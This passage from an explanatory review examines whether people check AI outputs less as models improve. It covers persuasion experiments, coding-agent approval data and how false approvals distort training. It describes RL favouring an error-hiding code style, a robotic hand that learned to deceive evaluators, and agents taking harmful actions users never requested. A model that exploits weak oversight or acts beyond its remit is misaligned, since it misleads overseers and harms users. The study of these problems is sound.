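The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. The table shows the share who switched on the fifth question.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Students told the answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
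| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The rates of switching answers were very high partly because the student had felt unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The third experiment removed that advantage. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Among students who talked with the model and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

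Other students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint naming the model's answer, with no argument for it. Of these students, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. People seem to approve many wrong answers that they would not approve without a fluent argument.

Students without feedback did notice some of the errors. On the early questions in the second experiment, the model that was always wrong persuaded them to change their answer 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the model that was always right. Yet resisting its early errors did not make them more sceptical when the model disagreed with them on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

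This would explain why Beck's annotators did not react to three early errors, while the spacecraft students, who knew the aid had failed, did. Users of AI products are usually more like the annotators. If code written by an assistant charges customers twice, the developer may not hear about it for weeks, and by then may not connect the complaint with that code.

The experiments are less informative about checking itself. The students could not look anything up, so they could only compare the model's argument with what they already knew. They also had no financial reason to be right, and the model argued as persuasively as it could. An assistant that makes honest mistakes might be less convincing.

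### More accurate AI and less effort

Jones's students had to work out for themselves how good the model was. In the experiment by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people knew the AI's accuracy from the start. The paper begins with a model of when checking is worth the effort. Suppose that a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a job candidate and concludes that the candidate is good with probability $P$. Deciding at once gives the right answer with probability $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger. Studying the application always gives the right answer but has a cost $C$, measured in the same units as the value of a right decision. The recruiter should therefore study the application only when

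$$C < P < 1 - C.$$

If $C$ is 0.1, a recruiter who is 85% sure after using the AI will study the application and decide correctly, but one who is 95% sure after using a better AI will skip that work and be wrong 5% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though skipping the work is sensible from the recruiter's point of view.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters had to click to reveal the parts of an application, and the website logged their clicks and the time they spent. One group had no AI. The other groups each had an AI, which was right about 75% of the time in one group, about 85% in another and always in the third. Recruiters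 received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the remaining 32.

Recruiters followed the AI more often when it was more accurate. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI and clicked more, although the difference in clicks was less certain. Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random, these results are better evidence than a comparison of people who happen to use different tools. They support the idea that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is good.

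The effect on accuracy is much weaker than many accounts suggest. Harvard Business School's AI Institute calls the results "clear and striking" in its summary, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's regressions that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the AI that was 75% accurate and 74.4% with the one that was 85% accurate. The one-point gap between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The groups differed significantly only on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence.

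Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done far better by always following it. They ended up about 11 points less accurate than the AI, so for every 100 applications they must have overruled about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. With the 75% AI, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. This is a problem for the assumption in Dell'Acqua's model that effort leads to the right answer. When reviewers are less accurate than the AI, more checking can replace false approvals with false rejections, and the labels may not improve.

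The recruiters may also have reacted more to the wording of the instructions than to the percentages. Collins notes that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some". Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. Even if the effort result holds, it mostly concerns how the AI was described, because the recruiters had only eight practice applications in which to see it succeed.

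### Changes within the same people

A comparison between groups cannot show that any particular person checked less over time. Most of these experiments also measured the same people more than once, and those results are more mixed.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half of the main task than in the first. This happened across conditions, including the one with no AI, so an AI's success cannot fully explain it. Accuracy hardly changed between the halves. Dell'Acqua suggests that the recruiters were getting tired but also more efficient.

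Beck's annotators spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the remaining seven. The same three tables always came first, so the drop could reflect declining effort or just that those tables took longer to read. Each annotator saw the other seven tables in random order, with four wrong figures among them, but the software did not record the order, so the data can't show whether annotators missed more errors towards the end.

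Jones and colleagues tracked how often people switched to the model's answer over successive questions. When students received feedback on a model that was always right, the rate rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the rate did not change systematically. A fourth experiment tested whether a good record increases reliance, using 263 decision-makers recruited online, all of whom received feedback. They switched to the model's answer 83% of the time on the first question and 90% of the time after four correct answers, but the increase was not significant. In a further analysis that accounted for whether the model was arguing for a true answer, the rate did increase, from 74% to 90%, but this analysis compared different groups of people.

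Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, the usual account of complacency, in which success wears down a user's caution, needs some adjustment. Many new users would have little caution to begin with, and they could remain complacent simply because they never find out about the failures. However, five short conversations are a weak test of what happens over months of use.

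The longest of these studies, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), lasted four weeks. In this online MIT Media Lab study, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on new items fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. Their agreement with the chatbot, which the researchers measured using key phrases such as "that makes sense", rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, mostly in the first two weeks.

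The same participants came to agree more with the assistant, but this was not a rise in false approvals. Before the study, the researchers had removed the items that their AI system got wrong, so participants had good reason to believe it. The fall in unaided accuracy is also hard to attribute to the chatbot, because no comparison group did the same task without one. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness within a session may have contributed. An earlier study of 80 people by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found that unaided accuracy after using the chatbot returned to its starting level of about 60%.

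Rani and colleagues also classified 14 of the 67 participants as "Dependency Developers", who had moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. They based this on what participants wrote about their own thinking in weeks 0 and 4, not on how often they accepted errors. The category also seems loose, because the paper quotes one participant's admission of being "fairly passive" as an example of both this group and another that had become more sceptical of AI. At most, the group suggests that some people become dependent while others do not, in which case an average across users would hide the decline.

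Other studies show that people accept many errors, but not that their checking declines over time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them. Those who let more of it into their finished work tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole passages. Some had doubts and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. Asking the same chatbot again is not checking, because its reply is not independent of the original mistake. These patterns distinguish careful people from careless ones, but the careless ones may have worked that way from the start.

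The overall catch rate of 13.6% in Anthropic's figures shows that acceptance was high. The rate was lower later in sessions, which is consistent with a decline in checking but does not establish that any individual's checking declined. None of these experiments measured how many errors the same people caught before and after a long run of correct outputs.

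## Usage records and surveys of checking

Companies record how people use AI products over months of ordinary work, much longer than most experiments last. These records show what users clicked but rarely whether the output was right, so a change in clicking usually has several possible explanations.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions.

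Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping it during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and it can include many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message set off about ten on average.

The rise in auto-approval looks like weakening oversight, since a developer who used to read each command now reads none before they run. More frequent interruptions only partly make up for this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

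Anthropic thinks experienced users have instead changed how they supervise. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they are needed. If so, forcing them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making the work safer.

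But interruptions could become more common even if nobody watches more closely. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide may be unrealistic, but a smaller one would still explain part of the increase. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show how large that part is.

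Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. A company that recorded every interruption as a rejection would therefore mislabel many of them.

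People who supervise by stepping in when something looks wrong will mostly catch obvious errors. The developer from the payment example would probably stop an agent that started deleting the wrong folder, but miss the faulty retry loop. Auto-approval also leaves no click to record. If a company counts every uninterrupted turn as accepted, it will include some that ran while the user was away from the screen.

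A developer who skips the prompts may still read and test the finished change before releasing it. Approval and interruption rates would not measure this checking.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company interpreted this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

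A reviewer who checks carefully and one who doesn't check at all can have nearly the same approval rate. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses all of them, and also refuses 2% of the safe ones out of caution, approves about 97% of commands. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands at random without reading any also approves 97%. Discrimination, $J$, is the share of dangerous commands refused minus the share of safe commands refused. It is 0.98 for the careful reviewer and 0 for the random one.

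An approval rate proves that there were false approvals only if it exceeds the share of outputs that are right. If reviewers approve a share $A$ of all outputs, and a share $p$ of the outputs are wrong, then the fraction of wrong outputs they approve is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-A}{p}.$$

With $A = 0.97$, this minimum stays at zero until more than 3% of commands are dangerous, and it reaches one half at 6%. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than that in ordinary use. The study of 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless clicking because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

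An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so the share they refuse may have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved and now propose fewer bad commands. The two figures may also cover different users or different kinds of prompt.

Users are much less likely to approve when the agent presents a plan. They reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic cites as evidence that they examine plans more closely than commands. But users also have more opinions about plans. Anthropic estimates that they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. They may reject a plan just because they want something done differently. The 39% therefore doesn't show how well users find errors in plans, although it does show that they don't approve every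 plan automatically.

The two kinds of approval also mean different things as labels. Someone who permits a command agrees to let it run but doesn't necessarily judge the resulting code to be correct. Approving a plan comes closer to judging the work, but the code written from it can still be wrong.

Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program to run. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

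These permissions change which commands the 97% covers. If people mostly write rules for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average. If the least careful people write the most rules, the remaining prompts should also come from more careful users. Both effects would tend to lower the approval rate, so a rate this high is evidence of careless review, but only weak evidence, because nearly all of the remaining commands may still be safe.

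Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which an automated classifier reviewed the actions. This suggests that people approve harmful actions in real work. But flagged sessions are not typical, and the users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing rule that the user had forgotten.

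### Whether users question finished-looking work less

People might also check less when an output looks finished. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides some evidence on this from 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot during one week in January 2026. Anthropic used a model to record whether the user in each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

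Users were less likely to evaluate the chatbot's work when it produced an artifact.

| Behaviour | Conversations with artifacts | Conversations without artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Points out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Users in conversations with artifacts were at least as engaged in other ways as users in conversations without them. They more often stated their goal (64% against 49.3%), specified a format (42.8% against 28.3%), and refined the work over several exchanges (94.1% against 84.5%). Across the whole sample, people who refined the work were far more likely to question the AI's reasoning than people who did not (17.9% against 3.2%). If refining were the only difference, users would have questioned the reasoning in about 17% of conversations with artifacts and 16% of those without. The actual rate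 for conversations with artifacts was only 13%.

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also suggests two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page, and users may test artifacts outside the chat. If the developer ran the payment code against a simulated time-out, the conversation would not show it. The index also did not measure polish, since it counted a rough script as an artifact but not an elegant explanation in the chat.

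Only the first of the three behaviours in the table comes close to checking in the strict sense. The data also cover only one week, so they cannot show whether people evaluate outputs less as they gain experience. Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users in later work.

### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover checking that leaves no trace in a product's records. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students and most daily users. They rated their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it" on a scale from 1 to 5. About 67% agreed that they double-check, and 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes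 that frequent users check routinely and that trust and checking are compatible.

This result depends heavily on five respondents who gave the same rating to all ten items in the survey, which suggests that they weren't paying attention. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This is consistent with either no relationship or a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less.

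Measuring each attitude with a single question adds to the uncertainty. People interpret "double-check" differently, and the same person might answer differently on another day. This noise tends to pull correlations towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each rating reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as about −0.18. That value lies within the interval calculated without the five inattentive respondents.

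Single questions like these can show how people see their own habits, and that a majority of frequent users believe they check, but not how often people check or how many errors they catch. Some respondents may count rereading an answer as double-checking it, and others may say they check because they know they should. A correlation between people is also weak evidence of change within a person.

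In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 specific tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own.

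People reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern among operators of automated systems.

Lee and colleagues' survey seems to contradict Pyae's, but critical thinking is broader than checking. For some of these workers, it included setting goals and writing better prompts. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described examining sources the AI had cited. Their confidence in the AI may also have been justified, if they thought less critically about tasks that it usually does well. Lee and colleagues began by showing everyone examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code. This helped people recognise their own habits but may also have encouraged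 them to report more critical thinking.

### Checking recorded by a browser

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages people opened instead of relying on self-reports of checking. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about half of them. A button next to each question opened a web search, and participants could also use any other source.

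Most people opened websites other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Those who reported more trust in chatbots, on a four-question scale, were much less likely to open such sites and more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. This is stronger evidence than Pyae's that trust and checking are related, because the researchers observed the checking and measured trust with several questions. However, they asked about trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because their searches had turned up errors.

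The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. But they could not direct their checking at the wrong answers, as they would need to for a small amount of checking to be effective.

People who opened more of these websites were not noticeably more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a quick search may have helped less than usual. Still, as with the spacecraft students, opening a source did not guarantee a successful check.

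### Experience, better models and different tasks

The Claude Code figures do not show that individual users changed their habits, because people who stay with a product differ from people who leave. For example, 200 of 1,000 new users might always use auto-approval while the other 800 never do. If 100 of the auto-approvers and 150 of the others reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% even though no one has changed their habits.

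The people who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends and holidays.

Models also improved while these users gained experience. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have paid less attention or had fewer mistakes to correct. For example, if errors per session had fallen from 10 to 5, and each intervention had corrected one error, the share of errors the staff caught would have risen from 54% to 66%.

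Estimates of success do not fully solve this problem, because they can depend on the same approvals. In its later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model judge whether each session had succeeded, using evidence that included passing tests, saved code changes and explicit confirmation from the user. If a user confirms success without checking, a failed session can look like a successful one.

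The tasks also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%. In a separate report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. Users interrupt more on complex tasks, so experienced users may interrupt more because their work is harder. The product's default settings also matter, since some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to turn it on.

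To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, including those who later leave. They would also need to compare new and experienced users using the same model version on similar tasks.

Click records alone could not show whether oversight had weakened or just moved to a different stage. Researchers could test this by placing known errors among the outputs at random points in each user's history and counting how many the user catches at every stage. If oversight weakens, experienced users should catch fewer of these errors overall. If it only moves, they should catch fewer at the permission prompt but make up the difference by interrupting the agent or reviewing the finished work.

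Researchers would also need to know how often the model is wrong. Suppose users approve every right output and half of the wrong ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, about 5% of their approvals are false. If it is wrong 1% of the time, only about 0.5% are false, even though the users are no more careful.

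## How unchecked approvals produce errors that follow the model's errors

A user can approve a wrong output by not checking it, or by checking it and missing the error. Let $c$ be the chance that the user checks an output and $d$ the chance that a check catches an error. If users approve everything they don't check, they reject a wrong output only when they both check it and catch the error. The false-approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that users approve, is then

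$$f = 1 - cd.$$

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes paid reviewers in much the same way. In its model, the final answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it.

Discrimination, $J$, also depends on the false-rejection rate $r$, the share of right outputs that users reject:

$$J = (1 - r) - f.$$

If users never reject a right output, $r$ is zero and $J = cd$, the chance that a user catches a wrong output.

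Suppose an early version of a coding assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Users check 80% of the outputs, including 160 of the wrong ones. They catch 90% of the errors they check, or 144, and approve the other 56 wrong outputs. A later version gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, but users check only 20% of its outputs, including 10 of the wrong ones. They catch 9 and approve the other 41 wrong outputs.

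| Per 1,000 outputs | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that users reject | 144 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs that users approve | 56 | 41 |
| Wrong labels as a share of all labels | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| False-approval rate $f$ | 28% | 82% |
| Discrimination $J$ | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A company that tracked only the overall accuracy of its labels would see it rise from 94.4% to 95.9%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI judges. A judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are right, yet be poor at telling right from wrong. The model's improvement also hides the effect of the decline in checking. If users had still checked 80% of outputs, they would have approved 14 of the 50 wrong ones instead of 41.

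Where the wrong labels fall matters more here than how many there are. If 41 label errors fell at random among the later version's 1,000 outputs, about 2 would land on the 50 wrong outputs and 39 on right ones, and $J$ would be about 0.92. The users' 41 errors all land on wrong outputs, so users mislabel about 82% of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones.

This matters a lot for fine-tuning on approved outputs. Users of the early version approve 856 outputs, of which 56 are wrong, so filtering by approval cuts the share of errors from 20% to 6.5%. Users of the later version approve 991, of which 41 are wrong, so filtering cuts the share only from 5% to 4.1%. If those 41 label errors were random instead, the share would fall to about 0.2%, although the company would also lose 39 good examples.

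On these numbers, the error rate among approved outputs is two thirds lower than among all the model's outputs early on, but only about a sixth lower later. The false approvals therefore don't make the model worse, but training on approvals does little to correct the mistakes that remain.

### How J affects the strength of the signal

In reinforcement learning on user verdicts, a right output receives an average reward of $1 - r$ and a wrong one receives $f$. The difference is $J$. Common algorithms compare each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs, so any reward that right and wrong outputs share cancels out, leaving only $J$.

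Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for a method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training has no systematic effect. They conclude that, as long as $J$ stays positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. A $J$ of 0.5 would roughly double the number of training steps needed. By the same rule, the fall from 0.72 to 0.18 would quadruple that number.

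The rule is only approximate, because this method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. The average gap between right and wrong answers is then $J/\sigma$, which barely changes in the example, from 2.05 for the early version to 1.91 for the later one. When users approve almost everything, the rewards vary little, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ magnifies the remaining difference.

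That result is less reassuring for small groups, because the formula describes very large ones. With eight answers per prompt, users will often approve all eight, and the model learns nothing from such groups, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward signals. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, 71% of groups would contain both approvals and rejections for the early version and 7% for the later one. With perfect labels, the figures would be 83% and 34%. The model's improvement therefore explains much of the loss, but false approvals remove about four fifths of the useful groups that the later version would otherwise have produced.

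A reward model similarly has fewer rejected outputs to learn from, with 144 per 1,000 early on and 9 later. Those 9 are the errors that users happened to notice.

### When the labels favour the worse output

So far, users have been equally likely to miss any error. This is class-conditional noise, and it weakens the signal without reversing it. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula for noisy labels. When the two error rates are constant, it says that users approve a kind of output that is right with probability $\eta$ at the rate

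$$a = f + J\eta.$$

If one kind of output is right 90% of the time and another 80%, their approval rates differ by $J$ times ten percentage points. With the later version's users, the rates would be 98.2% and 96.4%, a small gap that still favors the better kind. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) concludes more generally that, under this kind of noise, a ranking that is optimal for the noisy labels is also optimal for the clean ones.

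More data can make up for the weaker signal. A company would need, for each kind, about 200 perfect labels or about 1,270 of these noisy ones to detect the difference between the two kinds 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

The result changes if the chance of catching an error depends on how the output looks. Suppose the assistant can write code in two styles. Style A is plain and leaves its assumptions visible. It is right 90% of the time, and users catch 80% of its errors. Style B looks tidy and familiar, like the retry loop that charged customers twice. It is right 80% of the time, and users catch only 10% of its errors. If users approve every output in which they don't catch an error, they approve 92% of style A outputs and 98% of style B outputs. Training on these approvals therefore favours style B, which has twice as many errors.

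When users never reject right outputs, the only outputs they reject are errors they catch. The approval rate is therefore

$$a = 1 - ek,$$

where $e$ is the error rate and $k$ is the share of errors that users catch. Users reject 8% of style A's outputs ($0.1 \times 0.8$) and 2% of style B's ($0.2 \times 0.1$). Style B has twice as many errors, so it wins whenever users catch style A's errors more than twice as often. Here they catch them eight times as often.

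The labels fail to compare the two styles correctly, but measuring $J$ would not reveal this. $J$ is positive for style A (0.8), style B (0.1) and an equal mixture (0.33). The labels even meet the condition set in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, because users approve right code more often than wrong code within each style.

Menon and colleagues show that false approvals alone can cause a less accurate kind of output to be approved more often than a more accurate one. In one of their counterexamples, labellers make mistakes only on kinds of output that are wrong at least half of the time. If they approve half of the wrong outputs of those kinds, they approve 70% of a kind that is right 40% of the time, but only 60% of a kind that is right 60% of the time.

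They also prove that, without false rejections, the order is preserved if errors in the better kind of output are no easier to catch than errors in the worse kind. Checking reliable outputs less therefore doesn't reverse the order. Someone who rarely checks style A because it is usually right, and often checks style B because it isn't, would make style A look even better than it is. The order can reverse when a feature of the output makes errors harder to catch without making them rarer.

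If users never reject correct outputs, wrong outputs can't be approved more often than right ones, so training would still discourage errors that the model could recognise. Training favours wrong outputs over right ones because the model can recognise the style but not the mistake, which strengthens errors that the model cannot yet detect.

False rejections can make wrong outputs earn more reward on average than right ones. For example, if users reject 15% of right code in style A because it looks awkward, but approve 90% of wrong code in style B, the wrong code earns more on average. This happens whenever the false-approval rate for one kind of output and the false-rejection rate for another add up to more than 1.

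The damage also depends on the training method. Suppose the model writes half of its code in each style, so that 15% of it is wrong. Filtering the examples once by approval cuts the share with errors to 10.5%, because users catch some errors in both styles. The share in style B rises only from 50% to 51.6%. Reinforcement learning, however, can keep raising the probability of whatever earns more reward. If the model can change its style but not the accuracy of each style, it will move towards writing everything in style B, and its error rate will rise from 15% to 20%.

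A model can learn to exploit an error of this kind by producing the feature that hides it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as moving towards the object. Casper and colleagues add that a lack of time, attention or care can have the same effect as a missing view. A developer who doesn't open the code is in much the same position as the people judging the hand from flat images.

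### Evidence that appearance hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a reversal of this sort in people's judgments of language models. They told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked annotators who hadn't seen these instructions to mark errors. They also carefully marked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

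The annotators missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers with no special instructions, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A model trained on the annotators' marks would learn to avoid the more accurate style.

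A separate group's ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This is weaker evidence, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks aren't a perfect standard either.

Inattention does not seem to explain these results. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers taken from other questions, and annotators rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though an answer can be off-topic and true. The annotators may have formed an overall impression and let it influence how they judged each kind of error. Making users spend longer on each output would not necessarily fix this.

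The type of mistake can matter as much as the tone. Beck's annotators were much better at catching garbled digits than broken rules. At those catch rates, and ignoring false rejections, a model that broke the rules in 26% of its answers would get slightly more approvals than one that garbled digits in 10%.

### Why more users do not average the errors away

Collecting more approvals makes the estimated approval rates more precise. In the example, the estimates approach 92% for style A and 98% for style B, which still ranks the two styles in the wrong order.

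A company could instead ask several users to review the same output, but the result depends on how it combines their verdicts. Suppose nine users review each output, the majority decides, and each user catches errors at the rates above, independently of the others. The majority would catch 98% of style A's errors but fewer than 0.1% of style B's. It would approve 90.2% of style A's outputs and almost all of style B's, so majority voting would widen the false gap from 6 points to nearly 10.

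Rejecting an output when any reviewer objects works better if reviewers miss different errors. With ten independent reviewers, the chance that all of them miss an error in style B is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. But suppose that one in ten of style B's errors is obvious to everyone and the rest are invisible to everyone. Each reviewer still catches 10% of the errors, but because they all catch the same ones, the ten together also catch only 10%.

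Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated in this way. The same is likely among users, because developers who read code by its overall shape will tend to miss the same wrong assumption about time-outs, and people who have misunderstood a rule will approve the same violations of it. Beck's annotators caught some types of error much more often than others, which also suggests that their misses clustered. AI judges have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models used as judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

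### Why it can be sensible not to check

Let $q$ be the user's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the extra time an error costs if it surfaces later instead of now, and $C$ the time a check takes. Checking pays for the user when

$$q\,d\,L > C.$$

Dell'Acqua's rule for recruiters was similar but assumed that effort always leads to the right answer. Here a check may fail, and errors can vary in how much harm they do.

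Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and a missed error adds an hour of work. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 9% of outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 20%, each check saves the developer an average of 10.8 minutes of later work. At 5%, it saves only 2.7 minutes, so it makes sense to stop checking. Not everyone would stop at once, because checks are quicker for some tasks and missed errors add more work in others. A falling error rate could therefore reduce checking from 80% of outputs to 20% rather than from 100% to zero.

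*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also treats overreliance as a choice that weighs effort against benefits, and argues that explanations reduce it only when they make checking easier. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that people can sensibly defer to an AI even when they know they are more accurate than it is. If a person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, the extra five percentage points may not be worth the effort of working out an answer.

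The user's calculation leaves out the value of a caught error to the company and to everyone who will use the next model. At an error rate of 5%, a developer who skips the checks saves 2.3 minutes per output on average, and the company loses up to 45 rejections of wrong code per 1,000 outputs. If each rejection were worth more than about 51 minutes to other people, checking would be worthwhile overall, but the developer would still have no reason to do it.

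*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and an employer. In the model, the benefit of checking is proportional to how often the AI fails. It also depends on whether the worker could fix an error after finding it, so people have the least reason to check work they couldn't have done themselves. A better AI always leaves the worker at least as well off as having no AI, but it can leave the employer worse off because some workers stop checking, even though they are fully rational. A small difference in the ability to find errors can also determine whether a worker checks at all.

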